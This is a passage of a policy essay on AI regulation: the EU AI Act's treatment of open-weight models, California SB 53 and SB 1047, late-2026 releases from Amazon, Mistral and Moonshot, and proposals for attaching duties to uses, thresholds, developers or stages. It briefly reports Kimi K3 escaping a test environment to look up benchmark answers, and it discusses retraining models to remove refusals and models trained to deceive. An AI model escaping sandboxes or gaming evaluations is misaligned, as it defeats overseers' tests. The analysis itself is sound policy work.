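Ergo would probably fail this test, because Amazon's agreement for larger hosting companies closely resembles a separate commercial licence. Its acceptable use policy might pass on its own if it banned only seriously dangerous uses.

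The rule against research-only licences gives a university more documentation duties if it restricts its model to research, even when it does so to prevent misuse. Suppose a university trains a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes about 6.3×10^24 operations, enough to count as a general-purpose model but too few for the presumption of systemic risk. If the university lets people use the model for anything, it must produce only the copyright policy and the training summary. If it restricts the licence to research, it must also produce the technical documentation and the information for businesses.

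The university might have no duties if its upload falls under a research exemption or is not a commercial activity, but it could not safely assume this. Researchers who follow Wernick and Meding's advice to state a purely scientific purpose should therefore be careful about writing that purpose into the licence of a general-purpose model.

Many academic models escape these duties because they are small. While drafting the guidelines, the European Commission first proposed a lower compute threshold for general-purpose models, then raised it to 10^23 operations. It had decided that the smaller models among its examples, which academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. The higher threshold protects such groups without requiring proof of a scientific purpose, but it does not help a university whose model is as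 large as the one above.

#### Why models with systemic risk lose the exemption

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whatever their licence. The guidelines give little justification for this rule, but the limits of transparency are a good reason for it. Outsiders can test published weights, but the weights do not show which dangers the developer looked for, what it found or what it did in response. Outsiders also cannot start testing until the weights are published, when it is too late to stop the release.

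#### Which organisation is the provider

The provider is normally the organisation that developed the model, not the platform that hosts the files. If a research consortium has several institutions build a model, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, which may be a single university with little control over the others.

A developer can also try to keep its model out of the EU. If it supplies the model only elsewhere and clearly rules out use in the EU, a business that still builds the model into a system for the EU market becomes the model's provider and has to document a model it did not train. A developer that excluded Europeans would also find it hard to call its licence open source.

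### Who answers for a modified model

People who download a model often train it further, and the Act does not specify when this makes them responsible for the result. The European Commission considers them the provider of the modified model only if they have significantly changed its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it uses computation:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

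If the person modifying the model does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes one of its own thresholds. The limit becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

Suppose the example model has one trillion parameters. A third of its 2×10^26 training operations is about 6.7×10^25, roughly 20 times the fallback limit of about 3.3×10^24.

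| Further training | Compute used | Provider if the original compute is known? | Provider if it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 6×10^21 | No | No |
| 1 trillion tokens | 6×10^24 | No | Yes |
| 12 trillion tokens | 7.2×10^25 | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, a business that trains the model on another trillion tokens uses only 3% of the original training compute, but it may become a provider because the developer did not publish that compute figure. This could easily happen, since few leading developers disclose their training compute.

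A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55.

The Commission uses a fraction instead of a fixed number because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more computation than training a small one. It accepts that few modifications currently reach the limit, but expects more to do so as companies spend more on later training.

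Compute is a poor guide to one of the most worrying modifications, training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Someone could do this with a small set of examples and far less compute than any of these limits. The compute figure is only indicative, so a regulator could still argue that the modifier had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but that argument would be of little use against someone who uploaded the model anonymously.

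It is more practical to place these duties on the original developer. The Commission makes large-scale modifiers responsible because, it says, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee smaller changes, and the cheap removal of safeguards is among the easiest to predict. A developer that assesses an open-weight model only with its safeguards in place has probably not done enough.

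### California and the White House

California's SB 53 has no exemption for open-source models. Under the law, "deploy" includes letting others copy or modify a model, so a frontier developer that posts weights must publish a transparency report, whatever the licence.

California is more lenient than the EU towards people who modify a model, because SB 53 appears to count only the computing power a developer uses itself. The company that trained the example model on another 12 trillion tokens would be a provider in the EU, but the 7.2×10^25 operations it used are below California's threshold of 10^26. It could release a much more dangerous version without having to publish a report under California law.

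The White House's voluntary pre-release testing programme, begun in 2026, exempts American open models. This is backwards for safety, because testing before release is most valuable when the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards. The exemption is easier to defend as industrial policy. The Rundown AI reports that Amazon is pitching Ergo to businesses that want an American alternative to Chinese models, and a testing delay could put such a model at a disadvantage. The exemption would cover Ergo but not comparable French or Chinese models, although their weights pose the same kinds of risk. Because the programme is voluntary, the exemption may make little difference to a company that would have declined to take part.

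### The example model's fourth stage

The example model reaches its fourth stage when the company publishes the weights with a paper. In the EU, the Act presumes that a model this large poses systemic risk, so the company must meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, even if it uses the most permissive licence.

If the company was selling access to the model before releasing the weights, it has already written most of the documents, but it needs a new risk assessment. It tested the paid service with filters and monitoring in place, and those tests don't show what people can do with the model once they can run it themselves.

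Releasing the weights makes some of the company's other duties difficult or pointless. The company must report serious incidents, but it cannot see what downloaders are doing and may learn of an incident from the news. It must also protect the model from theft, even though anyone can already download it. The AI Office can fine the company or order it to take down the files, but taking them down would not remove existing copies.

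SB 53 may require little when a company releases the weights of a model it already offers. A company that has sold access to the model for a year could argue that the weights are neither a new model nor a substantially modified one, and that its old transparency report is enough. That report might describe safeguards that exist only on the company's servers. If the company had used the model only internally before releasing the weights, it would have to publish a full report.

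Downloaders may acquire duties of their own in the EU. The table assumes that the delayed rules for high-risk systems already apply.

| Downloader | What they do with the weights | Duties under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Biologist | Studies how the model represents proteins | Probably none |
| Start-up | Builds and sells a recruitment tool | Those of the provider of a high-risk system |
| AI company | Trains the model on 12 trillion more tokens and publishes the result | Those of the provider of a model with systemic risk |
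| Criminal | Trains away the refusals and attacks computer networks | None that would deter them; criminal law applies |

The start-up needs information from the original developer to meet its own duties. It gets that information because the example model is too large for the open-source exemption. With a smaller, exempt model, the start-up would have had to rely on whatever the developer published about the model's use and limitations.

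### Three releases of late 2026

Ergo was one of three very large open-weight models released within six weeks. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in late October, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. Each company took a different approach to safety.

#### Ergo

Amazon is marketing Ergo on speed, price and coding ability. Its announcement compares the model with twelve others and explains that customers wanted open weights so they could run a model on their own hardware or adapt it to their own data. Amazon also provides a model card on Hugging Face.

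The acceptable use policy in Ergo's licence gives Amazon legal grounds to act against someone who misuses the model, but Amazon would first have to discover the misuse and identify who was responsible. The requirement for larger hosting companies to sign a separate agreement might be more useful, since Amazon could make them monitor their customers. However, that clause looks more like a way to protect Amazon's cloud business.

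#### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). This order is sensible because a company can still fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't undo the release of the weights.

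But Mistral kept training the model during those weeks. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the extra training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the score rose from 28% to 41%. Unless the testers also received the newer versions, they did part of their testing on a weaker model than the one Mistral published.

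Mistral also reported that the final model refused an average of 96.6% of malicious requests related to hacking, drawn from three public sets of harmful prompts, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This figure is useful to a business that plans to run the model unchanged, but a regulator can learn little from it about the risk from attackers, who can retrain the model to comply. To help regulators assess that risk, Mistral would need to report how well the model can hack once someone has removed its refusals.

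#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to weaken the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more computation spent on later training. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 had come under scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

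As Moonshot extended the training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task to make the program run arbitrary code.

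| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Removing the data eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Maier calls the comparison rare and worth having, but notes that 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download. The company had planned to publish the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were available.

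Moonshot's disclosure is more useful than Mistral's refusal rate for judging the risk of misuse, because it describes what the published weights can do. But it is less complete in other ways. Maier found no information in the launch post about training data, computation or changes to the architecture, which are basic entries on an ordinary model card.

| | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
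|---|---|---|---|
| One safeguard | Acceptable use policy | Trained refusals | Removal of hacking data |
| How a downloader could defeat it | Ignore it | Retrain the model to comply | Train the skill back in |

#### Which laws apply to them

Outsiders cannot be sure which of these models exceed the legal thresholds, but they can make estimates. Franzen reports that Mistral trained its model for roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip averaged 10^15 operations a second, which is plausible for this hardware, the total was:

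4,000 chips × 5.2 million seconds × 10^15 ≈ 2×10^25 operations

That is about twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk but a fifth of California's threshold for a frontier model. KIberblick reports that Ergo uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token, and the rule of thumb counts only those. Ergo would cross the EU's threshold after about 30 trillion tokens of training, an ordinary amount for a large model, but California's only after about 300 trillion.

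SB 53 therefore probably does not require a transparency report for either model, unless reinforcement learning added far more computation than these estimates allow for. The EU may require a full set of documents for both. Amazon and Mistral have signed the EU's code of practice, so the AI Office may hold Model Reports with much more detail than the companies have published.

### The case for lighter duties

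Supporters of open models argue that publishing the weights makes much of the paperwork unnecessary. Researchers can run their own tests, examine the model's internal calculations and repeat one another's work without the developer's permission. Unlike many paid services, a downloaded copy also stays the same, so an auditor who examines the published weights knows that downloaders received that version.

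Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the limits of this argument. Anyone with enough hardware can now test how well the model hacks. But they cannot check Moonshot's claim about the effect of removing the data, because the company used its own test and did not release the version trained with that data. Access to the weights is a good substitute for a developer's test results, but not for its account of how it built the model and why it judged the release safe.

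Another argument is that small developers and universities would bear most of the cost. A company that sells access to its model can spread the cost of documentation across its customers, but a group that gives its model away has no sales revenue to cover it. If the paperwork is too heavy, the group may keep the model to itself, and other researchers couldn't study it.

This is a good reason to exempt small models but a weak one for exempting all open models. Amazon can afford any documentation duty in existing law, and a company that trains a trillion-parameter model on 4,000 advanced chips is not a small builder either. An exemption can also shift costs to the model's users. If the developer does not document its model, every small business that builds on it may have to repeat the same tests, which one developer can usually do more cheaply than hundreds of users.

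#### Publication as protected speech

In the United States, developers can also argue that the Constitution protects the publication of weights as speech. The argument draws partly on a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a government licence to post encryption code online. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, holding that programmers use source code to communicate ideas, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

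Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is, because they come from a training run rather than a programmer and nobody can read them directly. But scientists do exchange and study weights, so a university that posts them to support a paper has a better claim to speech protection than a company that posts them to win customers for its cloud service.

The argument is also stronger against a ban or a licensing system than against the duties discussed here, because a developer that has to publish a risk report may still publish its weights. The developer could object that the state is forcing it to speak, and such objections sometimes succeed. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the Constitution by making social media companies report on how they moderated certain kinds of content. Courts are more tolerant of requirements to state plain facts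 about a product, so a duty to disclose training compute or test results is more likely to survive a challenge than a duty to give opinions on contested risks. Confidential reports and outside audits raise fewer questions about public speech, though they still compel disclosure.

### The case for heavier duties

The main argument for heavier duties is that a developer cannot undo a release. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability in the published weights, it can only warn people. Constantin adds that safety researchers consider the safeguards on open models weaker than those on closed ones.

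Moonshot replies that a release should be judged by what it adds to the tools attackers already have. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, higher than K3.1 Pro. If attackers can already download a better model, withholding K3.1 Pro would achieve little.

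The comparison with DeepSeek is more relevant than the one with closed models, whose owners can monitor users and block them. Maier also points out that outsiders cannot verify Moonshot's comparison with closed models. But if every developer measures itself against the last release, each can truthfully say that it has added little while the abilities of open models keep rising. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent this gradual rise, although regulators would have to agree on a test and decide when defenders were ready for a higher limit.

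The fact that a release of weights can't be undone is a better argument for earlier duties than for more duties. A transparency report published on the same day as the weights satisfies SB 53, but by then nobody can act on a warning in it. If the model were a paid service, the company could still respond after publishing the report. A developer could complete its risk assessment and outside tests while the model is available only through its own servers, and then publish the weights of the version it tested. Mistral's staged release came close to this, except for the additional training.

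The other main argument for heavier duties is that people who download a model can remove its safeguards, so tests of the intact model underestimate what an attacker could do.

Supporters of open release reply that defenders benefit from the same abilities. Moonshot gives the example of teams that check old software that rarely gets a security review, and argues that such abilities should spread gradually instead of staying with a few companies. Defenders may also need a model without strict refusals, because finding a flaw and proving it is real can look much like an attack. This is a serious argument for publishing some capable models, but it does not weaken the case for first testing them in the form an attacker would use. A company that believes its model will help defenders more than attackers should be able to provide evidence before it uploads the weights.

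## Four proposals for where the duties should attach

Some proposals would attach duties to a stage of a model's life, for example by requiring developers to test open weights before uploading them. Others would attach duties to the products people build with a model, to the model's size or abilities, or to the company that trained it. The choice depends largely on where one thinks harm comes from.

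Three very different models help to show what each choice would cover:

- A doctoral student trains a model with 100 million parameters to lie under certain conditions, in order to study ways of detecting lies. The run takes about 10^18 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the example model's total.
- The company behind the example model has finished training it and lets only staff use it. Assume the company spends several billion dollars a year on AI research.
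- A start-up with 30 employees adapts a small open-weight model to rank job applicants, and sells the resulting tool to employers.

### Products and their uses

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded the online education company Coursera, argued in Time in 2024 that legislators should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. He was opposing SB 1047, the stricter forerunner of SB 53.

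Ng argues that harm comes from how a technology is used. An electric motor can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer can't control which. He therefore thinks it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. He cites a Senate bill against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and federal guidance on fake product reviews as examples of this approach.

Ng's argument also assumes that a developer can't write a useful safety document without knowing what people will do with the model. He doesn't state this, but it fits his view that safety depends mainly on the application, and the trouble developers have with the "intended use" section of a model card supports it. His remaining premise is that paperwork harms research. If compliance costs rise, he expects fewer developers to release open models, which academics need in order to find and fix flaws.

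Governor Newsom partly agreed in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The bill would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. But he also called for safety protocols and said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He warned that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". That objection supports covering more models, regardless of their use.

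The motor analogy is stronger against liability than against documentation. A motor manufacturer isn't normally responsible for a customer's bomb, but it does tell customers how much current the motor draws and how hot it can safely get. Gebru and colleagues modelled their datasheets on this practice. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, also defended the bill's liability provisions. In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, he noted that the state could sue only in extreme circumstances, and that people take such lawsuits for granted in the car, aircraft and medical industries.

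The premise about documents is only partly true. A developer can't say how fairly a general-purpose model would rank job applicants until someone builds a hiring tool with it, but it can measure how well the model can hack computers without knowing who the customers will be.

The claim that harm comes from use is harder to defend after the July 2026 break-in, which involved a model that had no customers. Ng's supporters could reply that breaking into computers was already illegal, and that California has sued OpenAI under older laws. But those laws gave officials no information beforehand. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a model may develop a tendency to deceive during training, and that users will rarely be able to detect it. It makes little sense to place duties on users if the model is defrauding them.

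Rules based on use can also be more burdensome than they look. Until March 2025, Texas legislators were considering HB 1709, which would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions affecting people's access to jobs, banking, insurance and other services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that, in Ball and Ramakrishnan's view, it could have covered an employer that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chose who saw the ad. Their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted, but a larger employer could have faced the same problem. Better drafting could mostly solve this, for example by applying the law only to tools that score, rank or reject applicants.

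Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, gives a more practical reason to focus on applications. Governments already regulate how people use AI within their borders, but would find it much harder to control the development of ever more capable systems worldwide, partly because compliance is difficult to verify. This is a serious argument against relying on global limits, but a weaker one against asking a Californian company for a risk report, since officials can inspect its premises and question its staff.

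Under Ng's proposal, the hiring start-up would have the most to document, which seems right. A biased tool could keep thousands of people from being hired, and the start-up knows the tool's use well enough to test it for bias. The student would have no duties, and the company with the staff-only model would have none unless employees put it to a regulated use.

### Models above a threshold

Supporters of SB 1047 reasoned that catastrophic abilities would appear first in the most capable models, and that training compute was a workable way to identify those models in advance. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, adds that the largest training runs cost so much that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators can tell which companies are preparing larger runs by tracking the resources they need, but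 warns that rules based on training compute will become less effective if pre-training stops driving progress.

The June 2024 version of the bill, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Legislators amended the bill again before the veto, but this version is a clear example of combining a threshold with early duties.

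| When | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model, prepare a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol naming the tests it would run |
| Before using the model or offering it to others | Assess whether it could cause critical harm, and add reasonable safeguards |
| From 2028, also before use or release | Obtain a certificate from an accredited outside auditor |
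| After a safety incident | Report it within 72 hours |

"Critical harm" included mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The assessment was due before the developer used the model, so the duty would have applied even to models kept inside the company.

The fines were also larger than under SB 53, which caps them at $1 million per violation. The state could seek up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million.

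The committee argued that the requirements were not onerous, since they applied only to very expensive models and broadly matched what developers already said they did. It also rejected the fear that the bill would require a permanent kill switch in open models, because the shutdown requirement covered only the copies that developers controlled.

#### A rough and ageing proxy

The main objection is that training compute is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did better on many tasks when given more time to think, which a training-compute threshold does not measure. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini.

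It is also unclear which computation to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to generate synthetic training data or to repeat part of a run that failed. They also imagine a covered model designing a more efficient successor that needs too little computation to reach the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

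SB 1047's cost condition was meant to keep its compute threshold from capturing ordinary models as computing got cheaper, but it would also have let equally capable models escape the bill's duties. If a training run cost $150 million and the price of computing then halved, a second company could repeat the run for $75 million, below the $100 million cutoff, and have no duties under the bill, although its model would be just as capable. A state agency could have updated the compute threshold from 2027, but only legislators could have changed the cost cutoff.

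Supporters can reply that a threshold only has to identify models worth examining. If it covers a harmless one, the developer has written an unnecessary report. This is a good defence of light duties but not of expensive audits, and it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a capability threshold would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring new duties. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by having outsiders run the tests, but they would still need a simpler rule to decide which models to test.

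The staff-only model would clearly exceed SB 1047's threshold, so its developer would have had duties before training it and before letting staff use it. The student's model and the hiring tool would fall far below the threshold.

### Developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the duties to the company. Their illustrative law covers any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They stress that legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on computing power.

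Their central premise is that much of the danger at the frontier doesn't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a new training method that a foreign government then steals, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own two models that are dangerous only in combination, such as a very capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weak model trained on secret data about them. A separate report on each model could miss the risk of connecting them.

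They compare AI companies with banks. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, so financial law often regulates the institution. A drug that has left the factory usually doesn't become riskier because of what its manufacturer does next, so drug law focuses on the product. The bank comparison works well for a model that a company runs on its own servers and keeps changing. Published weights are more like the drug, because the developer no longer controls them.

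Companies also change more slowly than models. Legislators who aren't AI specialists can track which firms spend the most without following every change in training methods. A high spending threshold protects start-ups and lets regulators concentrate their few experts on a handful of companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would also avoid disputes like those under SB 53 over whether a company has "substantially modified" a model, because nobody would need to decide where one model ends and another begins. The law could instead require a company to disclose at regular intervals any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in the models it is "training, storing, or deploying", which would include research models from the start. The company would also have to disclose any especially risky decision it made between reports.

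A spending trigger also suits unreleased models better than SB 53's revenue test, because a company that sells nothing still has to pay for its training runs. But a start-up that raised $1 billion in total would probably spend it over several years and never reach the threshold.

#### Evasion and small developers

A developer could try to avoid the rule by splitting its research spending among several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. So few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be easy to notice.

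They work less well for small developers. Suppose 15 researchers with $20 million train a model on the outputs of a stronger one and publish its weights, and the model turns out to give expert help with biological weapons. The group has spent a fiftieth of the threshold amount, so it would owe no report before publication, and nobody could recall the weights afterwards.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if many groups can build such models, and admit that they have no very good answer. They consider strict limits on using and possessing powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt that the limits would work without international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, partly by using frontier models.

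They reply that large developers would still pose distinctive risks, so a law covering them would be necessary even if it wasn't enough. One could add that the largest companies usually reach a dangerous capability first, so a government could learn from their reports what smaller groups may soon be able to do. This would help only if the government used the time to prepare.

A more recent proposal would place all frontier developers under a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one. Critics fear that the industry would capture the organisation. To address this, Lawfare recommends designing its governance carefully and having a federal agency supervise it.

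Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover the staff-only model because its developer spends enough. It would not cover the hiring start-up, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say they are not proposing rules for narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims. The student would be exempt unless the university spent more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI.

### Stages of development

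Duties could also be imposed as a model moves from training to internal use to release. In a 2025 report, Apollo Research, which published Pistillo's memorandum on the EU AI Act, drew attention to the governance of internal deployment. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined federal legislation that would apply well before a model reaches customers.

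One argument for early duties is that models can cause harm before release, as in the July break-in. Kwon and Casper add that internal deployment is "upstream" of external deployment, because companies use their best internal systems to design later models. They also observe that oversight of other dangerous industries starts before there is a product. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial plans before testing begins.

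Amodei's plan, as described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), would require companies to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they begin training it or deploying it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents, with sensitive details going only to regulators or independent evaluators. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

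Evaluators working inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. This would partly solve the problem that regulators can't ask about a model they don't know exists. A company would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has already adopted a voluntary 14-day wait after training each model.

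The stages are hard to define because internal use often has no clear starting date. The start of a large training run is easier to identify. Measuring the waiting period from the end of training also avoids the need to decide when internal use began, but it causes problems if researchers retrain the model every week. A workable law would need to fix a date, such as the first time anyone outside the training team uses the model.

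The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but wants the public to have access to the model during it. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model may help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Release-based duties would then apply to the models that matter most for future development, and many more people would be looking for faults. The danger is that a company would feel pressure to release a model it considered unsafe, since otherwise it couldn't use the model for its most valuable work. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already believe their most powerful internal models can't be released safely. Patel's rule would require the companies to stop using those models to build new ones,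 which may be the right result, but it would also give them a strong incentive to persuade themselves that release was safe.

Amodei's plan would cover the staff-only model from the start of training. It would leave out the student and the hiring start-up only because it is limited to frontier models. If the same duties applied to every model, a student who ran 40 small experiments in a week would have to write 40 risk assessments. A rule based on stages therefore still needs a threshold for which models or developers it covers.

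### Whether early duties protect incumbents

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were asking for rules their smaller competitors couldn't afford. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly if they sell a single family of models, and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

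The point about fixed costs is correct. A limited audit costing $600,000 would take 3% of annual revenue at a start-up with $20 million in sales, but about 0.1% at a company with $500 million. Sacks's charge is less convincing if the duties apply only to frontier training runs, because those cost far more than an audit and a business that adapts a small model would have no duties. The charge would be stronger if legislators set the threshold too low or failed to update it.

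VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply, that small models also pose risks, especially if people can download and customise them with few safeguards. This is true, but it supports extending the duties to the developers Sacks wants to protect, which would make the fixed-cost problem worse.

The waiting period might help competitors if it applied only to models well ahead of the best already in use, because it would slow the leading company and give the others time to catch up. But Amodei also wants to limit how quickly capabilities advance across the industry, and the effect of that limit on competition would depend on how regulators applied it to companies that were behind.

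The committee's analysis of SB 1047 lists several industry trade associations among the bill's opponents, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, and Marcus described intense industry lobbying against it. Ng accused some makers of proprietary models of lobbying for rules that would hurt open-source competitors, but the industry opposition to SB 1047 doesn't fit a simple story of incumbents seeking regulation.

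Large companies could also benefit from a weak federal law that replaced stronger state ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, concludes that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that his company's support for regulation attracts accusations of regulatory capture. His motives matter less than the text of any eventual law, especially its threshold, who chooses the testers and which state duties it removes.

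### A federal bill with broad coverage and late enforcement

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, shows why a law's coverage and enforcement need to match. The bill, whose definitions Kwon and Casper analyse, covers anyone developing advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", whether or not they release it. Every covered developer would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme and, if asked, give the Department of Energy its code, training data and model weights.

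The programme would look for scheming and loss of control, which can arise before release. But the bill defines "deploy" as providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, and its main sanction is a ban on deploying without complying. Kwon and Casper read the bill as having no way to enforce the duty to participate against a developer whose system never leaves the company.

If the department asked for the weights of the staff-only model and the company refused, the company would be breaking the law, but blocking deployment would have no effect because the company had no plans to deploy the model. The department might never ask, because it might not know the model exists. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run such a system for years without detection unless an employee came forward.

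If the definition of "deploy" included internal use, the ban could apply to the staff-only model. Companies would also have to tell the department about each large training run.

Stanton reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats intend to make AI a priority when they take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

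### The three models compared

The table applies each proposal as its advocates describe it, using the June 2024 version of SB 1047.

| Rule | Student's research model | Staff-only frontier model | Hiring product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products and uses (Ng) | No duties | No duties, unless staff put it to a regulated use | Duties for the hiring tool |
| Models above a threshold (SB 1047) | No duties | Duties before training and before use | No duties |
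| Developers (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | No duties, unless the university is a very large AI spender | Included in the company's regular reports | No duties |
| Stages of development (Amodei) | No duties | Duties from the start of training | No duties |
| Federal bill | No duties, as it is not advanced AI | Must cooperate on request, but enforcement begins at release | No duties, as it is not advanced AI |

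None of these rules would normally burden the student, so the fear that paperwork will stifle small research projects is a weak reason to prefer one over another. The choice matters much more for the other two models. Ng's proposal is the only one that covers the hiring product and the only one that would usually leave out the staff-only model. A legislature worried about both unfair hiring and dangerous internal models could combine a use-based rule with one of the others. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for this, since they want laws to rely less on rules about models and uses but not to abandon them.

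Small changes in the facts can change the results. If the company let its staff-only model rank its own job applicants, a rule on hiring tools would apply immediately. If a large AI developer bought the hiring start-up, the new owner would exceed Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold, but a law about frontier risks might still not cover bias in the hiring tool.

The most troubling change would be for the student to download a powerful open-weight model, cheaply retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and post the result. None of the four proposals would require the student to document anything, because the student is not a large developer, has no product and has not begun a frontier training run. The retraining would also use far fewer than the 3×10^25 operations at which SB 1047 would have treated someone who modified a covered model as its developer.

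SB 1047 would instead have made the original developer responsible for lightly retrained copies of its model. It would have treated those copies as derivatives and required the developer to put reasonable safeguards in place against critical harm from them. Ng objected that no developer can guarantee what other people will do with its technology. The bill did not require a guarantee, but it did not specify which safeguards would be reasonable for weights that anyone can retrain.
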